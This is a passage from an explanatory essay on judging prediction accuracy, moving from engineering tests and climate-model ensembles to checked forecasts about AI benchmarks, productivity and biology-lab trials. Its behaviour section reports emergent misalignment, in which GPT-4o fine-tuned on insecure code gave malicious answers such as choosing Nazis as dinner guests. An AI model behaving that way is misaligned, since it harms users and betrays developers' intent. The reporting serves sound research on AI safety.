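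A proof test makes the prediction less important. Before a pressure vessel goes into service, engineers fill it with water and raise the pressure well above its working level. If the vessel holds, they know that this particular vessel was strong enough on that day, whatever their models predicted. They still have to consider corrosion, fatigue and heat, because the test doesn't reproduce them. Engineers also can't proof-test a reactor containment against a real meltdown. The method needs a load that they can measure and safely raise above its working value, and it is unclear what that load would be for an AI system.

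Soil engineers often can't test the finished structure either, so they take measurements while they build. In the "observational method", which Ralph Peck described in 1969, they list the ways the ground might behave worse than predicted and prepare a response to each. They then change the design if the measurements show they need to. This lets them start with an uncertain prediction and correct it as they go. But the method works only if there are warning signs before the ground fails and the engineer has access to someone with the authority to change the project halfway through.

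A search for trouble that finds nothing may be less reassuring than it seems. Christian imagines looking for a layer of soil that could liquefy in an earthquake. A single borehole has a 30% chance of detecting the layer if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. Suppose the engineer starts out thinking that the layer is as likely to exist as not. After three boreholes that find nothing, the probability that it exists is

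0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.95³) = 0.29

Three clean results have lowered the probability only from 50% to 29%.

If there are enough past failures, an engineer may be able to do without a mechanical model. Christian worked on a slope behind a warehouse, in limestone country where the usual stability calculations didn't apply, but there were good records of how often material had come down, from pebbles to large slides. He could estimate the yearly rate for each size of fall, multiply it by the likely damage and add up the results. The owners learned that cutting back the whole slope wasn't worth the cost, and chose local repairs and monitoring instead.

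A nuclear plant may have to withstand shaking expected at its site once in 10,000 years or less often, but instruments have recorded earthquakes for little more than a century, so estimates of the hazard rely partly on expert judgment. In the 1980s, two major studies of the eastern United States reached very different estimates for many of the same sites. A committee of specialists later concluded that the way such studies handled experts was often a bigger problem than the seismology. Its guidelines, published in 1997, set out structured panels whose members evaluate the whole range of defensible models rather than just argue for their own.

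In the formal panels that Winkler and colleagues describe, the organisers choose experts by published criteria, train them to express doubt as probabilities and give them the same background material. The experts study the question for days or months and then give their judgments, often separately. In some panels they then read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For a study of reactor safety, the experts met twice, about eight weeks apart. A pump manufacturer's employee could give evidence about the pump but could not join the panel because of the conflict of interest.

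Some details of the procedure are still matters of judgment. Winkler and colleagues advise asking about the extremes first, so that experts don't cling to their central estimate. But one study in their review found that intervals were sounder when people started from the middle.

Combining several experts' estimates can preserve disagreement that a single expert's interval would hide. Four of the seven embankment experts gave ranges that excluded the true result of 18.7 feet, but the other three did not, so an average of all seven probability distributions would have given it at least some chance. But a panel can't include a possibility that none of its members has thought of. And for earthquakes this rare, nobody can wait long enough to count how often the panel's intervals are right.

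## What disagreement reveals about accuracy

When nobody can wait for the result, disagreement between experts may be the only evidence of how accurate their predictions are. If the predictions differ widely, at least some of them must be far from the truth, but close agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, because every expert could be making the same mistake.

### The error identity

Call one team's prediction x, the average of all the predictions m, and the true result t. The team's error is x − t, and it has two parts:

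x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

The first part is the team's distance from the average prediction. The second is the shared bias, which is the same for every team. Squaring both sides gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t)

Now average this over all the teams. The last term drops out, because the distances x − m always average to zero. That leaves

average of (x − t)² = average of (x − m)² + (m − t)²

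The average squared error equals the variance of the predictions plus the square of their shared bias, which is the error of the average prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any set of predictions. The social scientist Scott Page calls a rearranged version the "diversity prediction theorem": the squared error of the crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions.

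Suppose five teams predict 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. Their average is 5, and their distances from it are −3, −2, −1, 1 and 5. The squares of these distances add up to 40, so the variance is 40/5, or 8. (The standard deviation in the earlier kilonewton example came from dividing by one less than the number of teams, a common convention that gives a slightly larger figure.)

Whatever the truth is, the average squared error is at least 8, so the root-mean-square error is at least √8, or about 2.83. It equals √8 only if the truth is 5. If the truth is 2.5, the shared bias is also 2.5, and the average squared error is 8 + 6.25, or 14.25.

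Anyone can calculate this minimum from the teams' predictions before the laboratory runs the test. In the blind round of the concrete-wall benchmark, the predicted deflections of the bent slab had a coefficient of variation of 97%. The organisers could therefore have known before firing a missile that the root-mean-square error would be at least nearly as large as the average prediction.

The minimum applies to the group as a whole, and squaring makes large errors count heavily. If the truth is 2.5, two of the five teams are within 0.5 of it, while the team that predicted 10 is off by 7.5. So when predictions spread widely, some or even most of the teams may still be quite accurate.

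Disagreement does not set a corresponding maximum on error. If the five teams had all predicted between 4.9 and 5.1, the true value could still be 50. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that low disagreement does not necessarily mean low error, because neural networks with a strong common bias will agree even on inputs unlike any in their training data.

Disagreement can still show where a new measurement would be most useful. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to reproduce a simple function that jumps between two values, starting from a single example. At each step they compared the networks' answers on 800 random inputs and supplied the correct answer for the input on which the networks disagreed most. The networks ended up significantly more accurate than networks trained on randomly chosen examples. This was a toy problem, but the organisers of an engineering challenge could use the same method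 to choose which of several designs to test.

The identity also gives a reason to average predictions, because the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the teams' average squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that the average prediction also has a lower expected error than a randomly chosen one under many other measures of error. Essentially, the measure only has to be strictly convex, meaning it penalises large errors more than proportionally.

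The average can meet this guarantee and still be less accurate than most of the teams. If the true value is 2.5, the average prediction of 5 has a squared error of 6.25, less than half of the 14.25 that the teams averaged. But the teams that predicted 2, 3 and 4 were all closer to the true value. A client who picked a team at random would have had a 60% chance of doing better than the average prediction and a 20% chance of getting the team that predicted 10.

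More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability and diversity play unequal roles in Page's theorem. If the last of the five teams had predicted 15 instead of 10, the variance would have risen from 8 to 22, but the squared error of the average would have almost doubled, from 6.25 to 12.25. The worse prediction would have raised the average individual squared error by more than it raised the variance.

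### Why adding teams soon stops helping

If teams' errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, averaging the predictions partly cancels the errors. If one team's error has a typical size of σ, the average of N predictions has a typical error of σ/√N, so averaging 13 teams' predictions would reduce the error by a factor of 3.6.

Teams in a challenge share textbooks, software and calibration data, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. The correlation ρ measures how strongly. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, give the typical error of the average when every pair of predictions has the same correlation:

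σ × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

If the errors of N predictions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent predictions. With 13 teams and a correlation of 0.5, that is 13/7, or about 1.9, so the 13 submissions provide slightly less information than two independent ones would. A thousand more teams would add almost nothing, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

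| Correlation between errors | What 13 teams are worth in independent predictions | The most any number of teams can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly conclude in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

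Correlation between the teams' errors also makes the spread of their predictions understate the size of those errors, because shared errors don't add to the spread. The standard deviation of the predictions is about √(1 − ρ) times the typical error, or 71% of it at a correlation of 0.5 and 32% at 0.9.

A single contest isn't enough to estimate the correlation, which requires the same teams' errors on many problems. Climate models provide something close to this. They simulate the climate of the whole globe, so researchers can compare each model's errors at thousands of places. Knutti and colleagues did this for surface temperatures from 1980 to 1999, using 22 models from research centres around the world.

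Averaging up to about five models reduced the error considerably, but adding more beyond ten hardly changed it. With all 22, the error was two to three times larger than if the models' errors had been independent. Knutti and colleagues estimate that about half of the typical error would remain even with an infinite number of models of the same quality. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of roughly a quarter between the models' errors, so averaging infinitely many of them would reduce the error only about as much as averaging four independent models.

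The largest errors shrank the least, and they tended to occur where many models misrepresented the same process, often because their grids were too coarse to capture mountains or the cold water that rises along some coasts. The models also tended to disagree most in these places, so their spread partly indicated where the errors would be large, but not their direction.

Models can also resemble one another for less obvious reasons. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that research groups share literature, ideas, test data and even sections of code. It cites a study in which sharing just one component, such as the ocean or the sea ice, made two models' results measurably closer. But every model should represent a process in the same way where the evidence clearly shows how it works, so independence matters for the parts that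 the evidence leaves open.

### Do predictions scatter around the truth?

Climate scientists have about two dozen models and cannot yet check their projections for 2100 against measurements, so they have had to decide what the spread of those projections means. They have mainly considered two interpretations, which Annan and Hargreaves (2011) call "truth-centred" and "statistically indistinguishable" in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*.

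In the truth-centred view, each model is the truth plus its own random error, so the truth should be near the models' average and each new model should help locate it. In the statistically indistinguishable view, the truth is like one more draw from the same distribution as the models, so it could be anywhere a model could be, including near the edge.

The same five predictions, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10, support different conclusions under the two views. If they scatter independently around the truth, each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The truth then lies outside the range from 2 to 10 only if all five teams erred in the same direction, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. But if the truth is a sixth draw, it has a 1 in 6 chance of being the lowest of the six numbers and the same chance of being the highest, so the probability that it lies outside the range is 1 in 3.

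| Range | Chance it contains the truth, if teams scatter around the truth | Chance it contains the truth, if the truth is one more draw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | 63% | 33% |
| 2 to 10 | 94% | 67% |

The two views differ more as the number of teams grows. With 13 teams, the chance that the truth lies outside the whole range of predictions is 1 in 4,096 in the truth-centred view and 1 in 7 if the truth is another draw. In the first problem of Sandia's 2011 study, all four teams predicted too low a force. The chance of four teams all missing on the same side is 1 in 8 in the truth-centred view and 2 in 5 if the truth is another draw, so this result modestly favours the latter view.

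The climate scientist James Annan applied the same reasoning to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In a blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), he calculated a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.4°C under the truth-centred view. When he treated the truth as one more draw, the same models gave a range of 2.1 to 4.4°C, which is more than three times as wide.

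Annan considers the first range absurdly narrow and the view behind it implausible. Modellers don't know the truth, so they have no way of building models that scatter evenly around it. If they could, building enough models would give almost perfect predictions without anyone learning anything new about the climate. In practice, observations routinely lie some distance from the models' average. Knutti and colleagues agree that the truth-centred view's main fault is its assumption that models are independent and centred on the truth.

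Annan and Hargreaves tested the alternative by sorting the models' values for a given place from lowest to highest and finding where the observed value would fall. If the truth is one more draw, the observed value should land in each position equally often. For temperature, rainfall and air pressure, the observations were spread nearly evenly across the positions. They fell in the middle slightly too often, which suggests that the models' spread was, if anything, too wide.

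Knutti and colleagues think the spread of the projections is probably too narrow. Most research centres submit only their best model, and nobody sets out to cover the full range of plausible models. This may be compatible with Annan and Hargreaves's result, because they tested the models on today's climate. Modellers often use present-day observations to develop and adjust their models, so the test wasn't blind. Annan acknowledges that the result doesn't show the models predict the future well.

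If the truth is one more draw, and so varies as much as the predictions do, any two teams' errors have a correlation of exactly 0.5, as in the 13-team example. This is because each error is a prediction minus the same truth, which accounts for half the error's variance. Knutti and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about a quarter for temperature, between the values expected under the two views. This roughly fits Annan and Hargreaves's finding that observations were a little closer to the middle than a random draw would be.

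*Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles* compares the two views on a later generation of models. It compares the average's error with the individual models' errors, and measures how quickly the average's error falls as models are added and how strongly the models' errors correlate. The indistinguishable view was the better assumption except for averages over large areas.

Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, find neither view fully satisfactory. The second view treats the Earth as another computer model, but all the models share limitations that the Earth doesn't have, such as incomplete physics and limited computing power. Sansom and colleagues therefore add a separate term for the difference between the Earth and a typical model. This term is the same for all the models, so its size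 can't be determined from their spread.

How wide an engineer should make the error bars on a set of blind predictions depends on which view the engineer takes. If the predictions scatter around the truth, the engineer can use their average with narrow bars. If the truth is like one more draw from the same distribution as the predictions, the bars should cover most of the spread. If the teams may also share a bias, the bars need to be wider still, and the engineer has to estimate the extra width from earlier tests on similar problems. Allowing for a shared bias is safest in earthquake engineering, where the average or median prediction for the San Diego column and the seven-storey building was consistently too low.

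### Who enters and which problems they get

The people who enter blind challenges may not represent the experts a client would hire. Many are volunteers with little time. A funded team could have checked its units and repeated its simulation with a finer mesh, which would probably have eliminated some of the worst errors in the 2012 Sandia challenge.

But extra time helps most with mistakes that one team makes alone. It wouldn't have given the Sandia teams the shear tests that were missing from the packet. If teams fixed their individual mistakes but not the ones they shared, their predictions would spread less and their remaining errors would be more strongly correlated. A contest between well-funded teams might therefore produce much closer agreement but only a modestly more accurate average.

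Weak entrants can also inflate the spread. In the five-team example, the prediction of 10 accounts for 25 of the 40 units of squared distance. Without it, the minimum root-mean-square error would fall from 2.83 to about 1.5. This is a good reason to look at the individual predictions as well as the standard deviation. But weak entrants don't explain the results in general. In the seven-storey building contest, the remaining groups still disagreed widely after Sattar and colleagues removed the five suspect ones.

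Who enters and what they submit can also narrow the spread. Two teams with nearly the same model will give nearly the same answer, and a team that submits only its best estimate leaves out other answers it considers plausible. Abramowitz and colleagues note that climate ensembles contain whatever models came from institutions with the resources and interest to take part, and the same is true of most contests.

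Knutti and colleagues give an example of how misleading this can be. Uncertainty normally grows with warming, but the models' projections for 2100 seemed to differ less for a high-emissions future than for two lower-emissions ones. This happened because fewer models had simulated the high-emissions case. The contradiction disappeared when Knutti and colleagues compared only the models that had simulated all three.

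Organisers also tend to choose difficult problems. Sandia deliberately picked shapes with no textbook solution, so its results are weak evidence of how well engineers can predict the strength of an ordinary beam. But organisers also make prediction easier by avoiding materials that give inconsistent results, even though a designer might have to use them. The wind turbine contest showed that predictions can also differ widely on more ordinary problems.

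When an engineer is predicting how a familiar design will behave, the firm's own record on similar designs is better evidence of accuracy than a contest on an unusual shape. A difficult contest is probably the closer comparison if the design is outside that record.

### Finding the best team beforehand

Even when the teams disagree widely, the best team's prediction may be very accurate. If the true value is 2.5, a client who hired either of the teams that predicted 2 and 3 would have received a good prediction. But if the true value is 9.5, those two are the worst teams to hire. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the client needs some other way to tell which team to trust.

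One victory is weak evidence that a team will predict the next problem well. The team that won on the rocking podium's weaker earthquakes did badly on the stronger ones, and the group that won in Toronto later made a large error at Delft. Two cases are too few to show how often winners repeat their success.

According to Knutti and colleagues, weather and seasonal forecasters often get better results by giving more weight to models that have done well, if they have enough past forecasts to set the weights. Climate models that simulate one aspect of today's climate well also tend to do well on others. For present-day temperature, averaging a few of the best models was more accurate than averaging all of them.

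Skill at reproducing today's climate is a much less clear guide to choosing between projections. Knutti and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's errors in present-day temperature and the global warming it projected. They also ranked 22 models on a wide range of present-day measurements and compared the rainfall projections of the best 11 with those of the whole group. The best 11 disagreed about as much as a random 11 would have. Selecting the best models therefore hardly narrows the range of projections. Those models may still be better at predicting the future, but nobody can check yet.

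Favoring the models that seem most skillful can make projections worse. Sansom and colleagues cite research in which weighting models by inaccurate estimates of their skill gave less reliable projections than weighting them equally. Abramowitz and colleagues note that selecting models only for their performance can produce a less accurate average than selecting them at random. This can happen because several of the top models may be closely related and share the same errors, which averaging doesn't cancel.

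Past performance is most informative when there is a physical reason to expect the same process to govern both the old result and the new one. Sansom and colleagues used such a link to project winter warming in the Arctic with 13 models. Sea ice reflects sunlight, so a model that starts with too much ice has more of it to melt and may warm too much as a result. Comparing each model's past climate with observations therefore helps to correct its projection. This correction lowered the projected warming by more than 2°C in some regions and reduced the uncertainty by up to 30%. Similarly, a client with a metal part likely to fail in shear should give more weight to a team's record on shear failures than to its overall ranking.

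## Predictions about AI systems that were checked

Experts have now made enough predictions about AI, before the results existed, that others can begin to judge their accuracy. Most of these predictions concern capability, usually the score that the best system will reach on a test by a certain date. Fewer concern what happens when people use AI systems, and very few concern behaviour, such as whether a model that has learned to do one bad thing will go on to do others.

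Sandia's teams had drawings of the plate, but someone forecasting the best score on a mathematics test three years ahead has to guess both which AI systems companies will build and how well those systems will do. The forecaster may understand AI systems well and still be wrong because companies spent more on training than expected.

### Test scores

In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the average probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

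| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000. But the four results weren't independent, so this figure overstates how surprising they were, as the 1 in 128 figure did for the embankment experts.

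The domain experts did better on AI, but the same tournament gives little reason to trust experts more about technology in general. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on carbon capture and less accurate on AI.

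Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. It helped little on the AI questions because most people had erred in the same direction.

Forecasters had made similar errors in earlier contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was far higher. Forecasters again guessed too low in a follow-up for 2023. Steinhardt's own forecasts for that year were much better. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at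 the 66th. Both are near the middle, which is consistent with good bounds, but two results are too few to measure how often outcomes fall within his bounds.

Forecasters as a group did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results on five tests, most of them related to AI research.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
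|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so the forecasters shared no consistent bias. They were predicting only one year ahead, which probably helped. They were also an unusual group, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who expect fast progress will tend to look skilful in a year of fast progress. But Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to take longer to reach that point did about as well, so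 selection may not explain much of the result.

Some of the disagreement came from the packet, as it had in the nuclear exercises. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which raised the best SWE-Bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated their reference figures only several weeks later, so some people were extrapolating from the old score. Less excusably, a few forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the average of the theoretical maximum scores for its seven problems.

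The benchmarks also had errors. An audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 examined 138 SWE-Bench problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved everything else but had never seen the expected answers might therefore have scored about 84%, less than the median forecast. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, after errors turned up in 42% of its problems. The forecasters' prediction of 40% was very close to the published score, but that score was an uncertain measure of mathematical ability.

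The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which had 339 experts when a 2025 paper described it (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets.

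Under the rules of the question, the 2026 result will therefore be at least 33%, so the median forecast was at least 19 percentage points too low. The gap looks smaller as a count of problems, because the set had only 15, according to a comment under the institute's post. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median forecast amounted to about two. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected much faster progress than the median suggested, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

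### The effect on people's work

Forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake when predicting how much AI systems help people in controlled trials. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran one such trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who carried out 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

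On average, economists predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The tools instead increased it by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The two groups had different training, and individuals within each group disagreed, but the group averages were only one percentage point apart and both missed by nearly 60 points. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and even after finishing the tasks they thought they had saved 20%.

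METR began a second trial later in 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. METR didn't trust either figure because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and kept some tasks out of the study, which probably removed tasks on which the tools would have helped most. The experts' predictions may have been closer to the truth for the tools of late 2025 than for those in the original trial.

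Forecasts of a trial in a biology laboratory showed a similar shared bias. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks related to reconstructing a virus, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Before the trial, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

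| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All, including 30 biosecurity experts | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Measured result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The measured rates match five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With numbers this small, luck could account for some of the error. The median forecaster predicted a 12% success rate with the internet alone. If that were the true rate, a trial of this size would still produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so the forecast may have been roughly right. Luck is a poor explanation for the error about language models, because even a true rate of 16% would produce four or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time.

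The virologists knew the laboratory work best, but their median forecasts were the least accurate. There were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be chance. Another possible reason is that experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. Consistent with this, the virologists overestimated even the novices who had internet access but no AI.

After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, 65 of the forecasters predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. Their median for the language-model group was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Repeated trials would probably vary more than this through chance alone, whereas in engineering challenges the predictions usually vary more than the tests. The forecasters had mostly moved towards the same published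 number.

In an earlier study, experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected judgments from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Nobody can yet check most of their estimates, which concerned the risk of epidemics. But the experts also generally expected language models to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Later tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

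So experts underestimated how well a model would answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much models would help beginners do it. These results are compatible because the model in the written test only had to answer a well-posed question, while a beginner in the laboratory had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, understand the advice and carry it out by hand.

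Whether a forecast turns out to be right can depend on the measure used. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had been wrong to doubt that models could meaningfully help non-experts. A forecaster who had expected no meaningful help would have been wrong by OpenAI's rating but right by Active Site's trial. However, the trial tested earlier models than GPT-5.2, the one Epoch AI was referring to. A company's decision about its own risk rating is also a different kind of evidence from a randomised experiment.

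Forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for AI, despite overestimating its benefits in both trials. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating growth. The organisers had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

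### Behaviour

The best-known failure to predict behaviour concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow harmful thing makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers at the non-profit Truthful AI and elsewhere discovered it in late 2024. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it a neutral question about whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis.

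Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told the AI safety podcast host Filan (2025) that his team had surveyed AI and safety researchers before releasing the emergent misalignment results, and that the researchers "really did not predict this kind of thing". In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called it a "little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which reports follow-up experiments, also describes the result as highly unexpected, but it relies on the same survey. An informal survey can show that a result surprised most people, but it is much less useful for estimating how widely their guesses spread.

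Evans's own team hadn't predicted the effect either. They were testing whether models could describe their own behaviour, and noticed that those trained on insecure code rated themselves as poorly aligned with human values. A colleague then tried open-ended questions. Evans suspected at first that the training had broken the model, so the team compared it with other models. One trained on nearly the same requests, but with secure code, showed almost none of the bad behaviour.

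Evans now has a plausible explanation. The extra training makes harmful code more likely, and one way to do that is to make the model's whole character more malicious, which then affects its other answers. Lambe would have put this explanation in class C1, because Evans worked it out after seeing the result. Evans also says nobody knows why the model gave misaligned answers to 6% of the questions the team had chosen in advance, rather than far more or far fewer. The figure was 20% on a smaller set of questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour.

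Even a researcher who had expected the effect would have struggled to predict those numbers, because they depend heavily on how the experimenter measures misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate varies with the training data, the model, the training setup, the choice of judge (usually another AI model that scores the answers) and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Sandia's teams had a similar problem with the definition of a visible crack. Two models can also have the same overall rate but misbehave in different ways.

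Some of the variation may be predictable from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded these as the model read the test questions before the harmful training, and could use them to predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. Such predictions would help researchers decide which questions to examine first. But the researchers already knew that emergent misalignment existed and what to measure, so predicting these scores is different from foreseeing the effect itself.

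Other researchers have begun to register predictions about model behaviour before running their experiments. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model retains during training, lists every registered prediction and marks each as passed, failed or impossible to score. The only prediction for its pilot experiment failed, and all four for the main training runs passed. The researchers may have learned enough from the pilot to predict the main runs, as engineers can from an open phase.

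Predictions in other studies fared worse. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tests how models that reason before answering interpret the words "some" and "or". Several of its registered predictions failed, as did all four of its proposed remedies. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), on how models represent information internally, also reports all of its predictions that failed. The researchers in both studies designed their own experiments and could choose what to predict, which gave them a considerable advantage over an outside team working from a packet sent by Sandia.

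Registering a numerical prediction is more demanding than registering only a direction. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) used measurements of single language models to predict a transition point for a whole network of them. The researchers recorded the predicted value, 0.435 ± 0.03, before collecting the network data. They calculated more detailed predictions, for individual claims, only after the network experiments. These later predictions used no network data, but they are weaker evidence of foresight because the researchers already knew the results.

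Experts can also struggle to predict the results of ordinary AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues gave 25 experts pairs of research ideas, such as two methods for tricking a model into breaking its rules, and asked which had performed better. A specially trained version of GPT-4.1 that could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time on language-processing research and beat the experts by a large margin. Guessing would be right half the time, so the experts cannot have done much better than chance.

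The trained system reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, all from papers published after the underlying model's training data ended. Ordinary frontier models such as o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. The necessary clues therefore seem to exist, but general knowledge of AI wasn't enough to find them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards. Both tasks test only whether a forecaster can pick the better idea, so an expert might choose correctly without knowing how much better it is.

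### Predictions that worked

AI developers have been far more successful at predicting training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability p, the loss for that piece is −log₂ p, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and 1/8 gives 3 bits. The developer averages the loss over a large amount of text.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast the loss of GPT-4 from much smaller models. It fitted their results to the formula

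L = aCᵇ + c

Here L is the loss and C is the computing used in training. The constant c is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model became, because text is never completely predictable. The exponent b is negative, so the part of the loss above c shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in computing.

Suppose three small training runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing and have losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64 bits. These figures fit the formula if c is 1, because the excess over 1 falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in computing, from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.64. A run with 10,000 times as much computing as the largest of the three is four more tenfold increases away, so its excess should be 0.64 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.26, and its loss about 1.26. Three runs are just enough to determine a, b and c, so a developer needs more runs to check whether the formula fits.

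OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. It made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using partial results, and measured the loss on its own private code, which wasn't in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, but it extrapolated only in size. OpenAI had trained all the models in the same way and measured them on the same text, and averaging over so much text removed most of the random variation. Engineers in a fracture challenge can't prepare by breaking a long series of smaller plates made by the same process.

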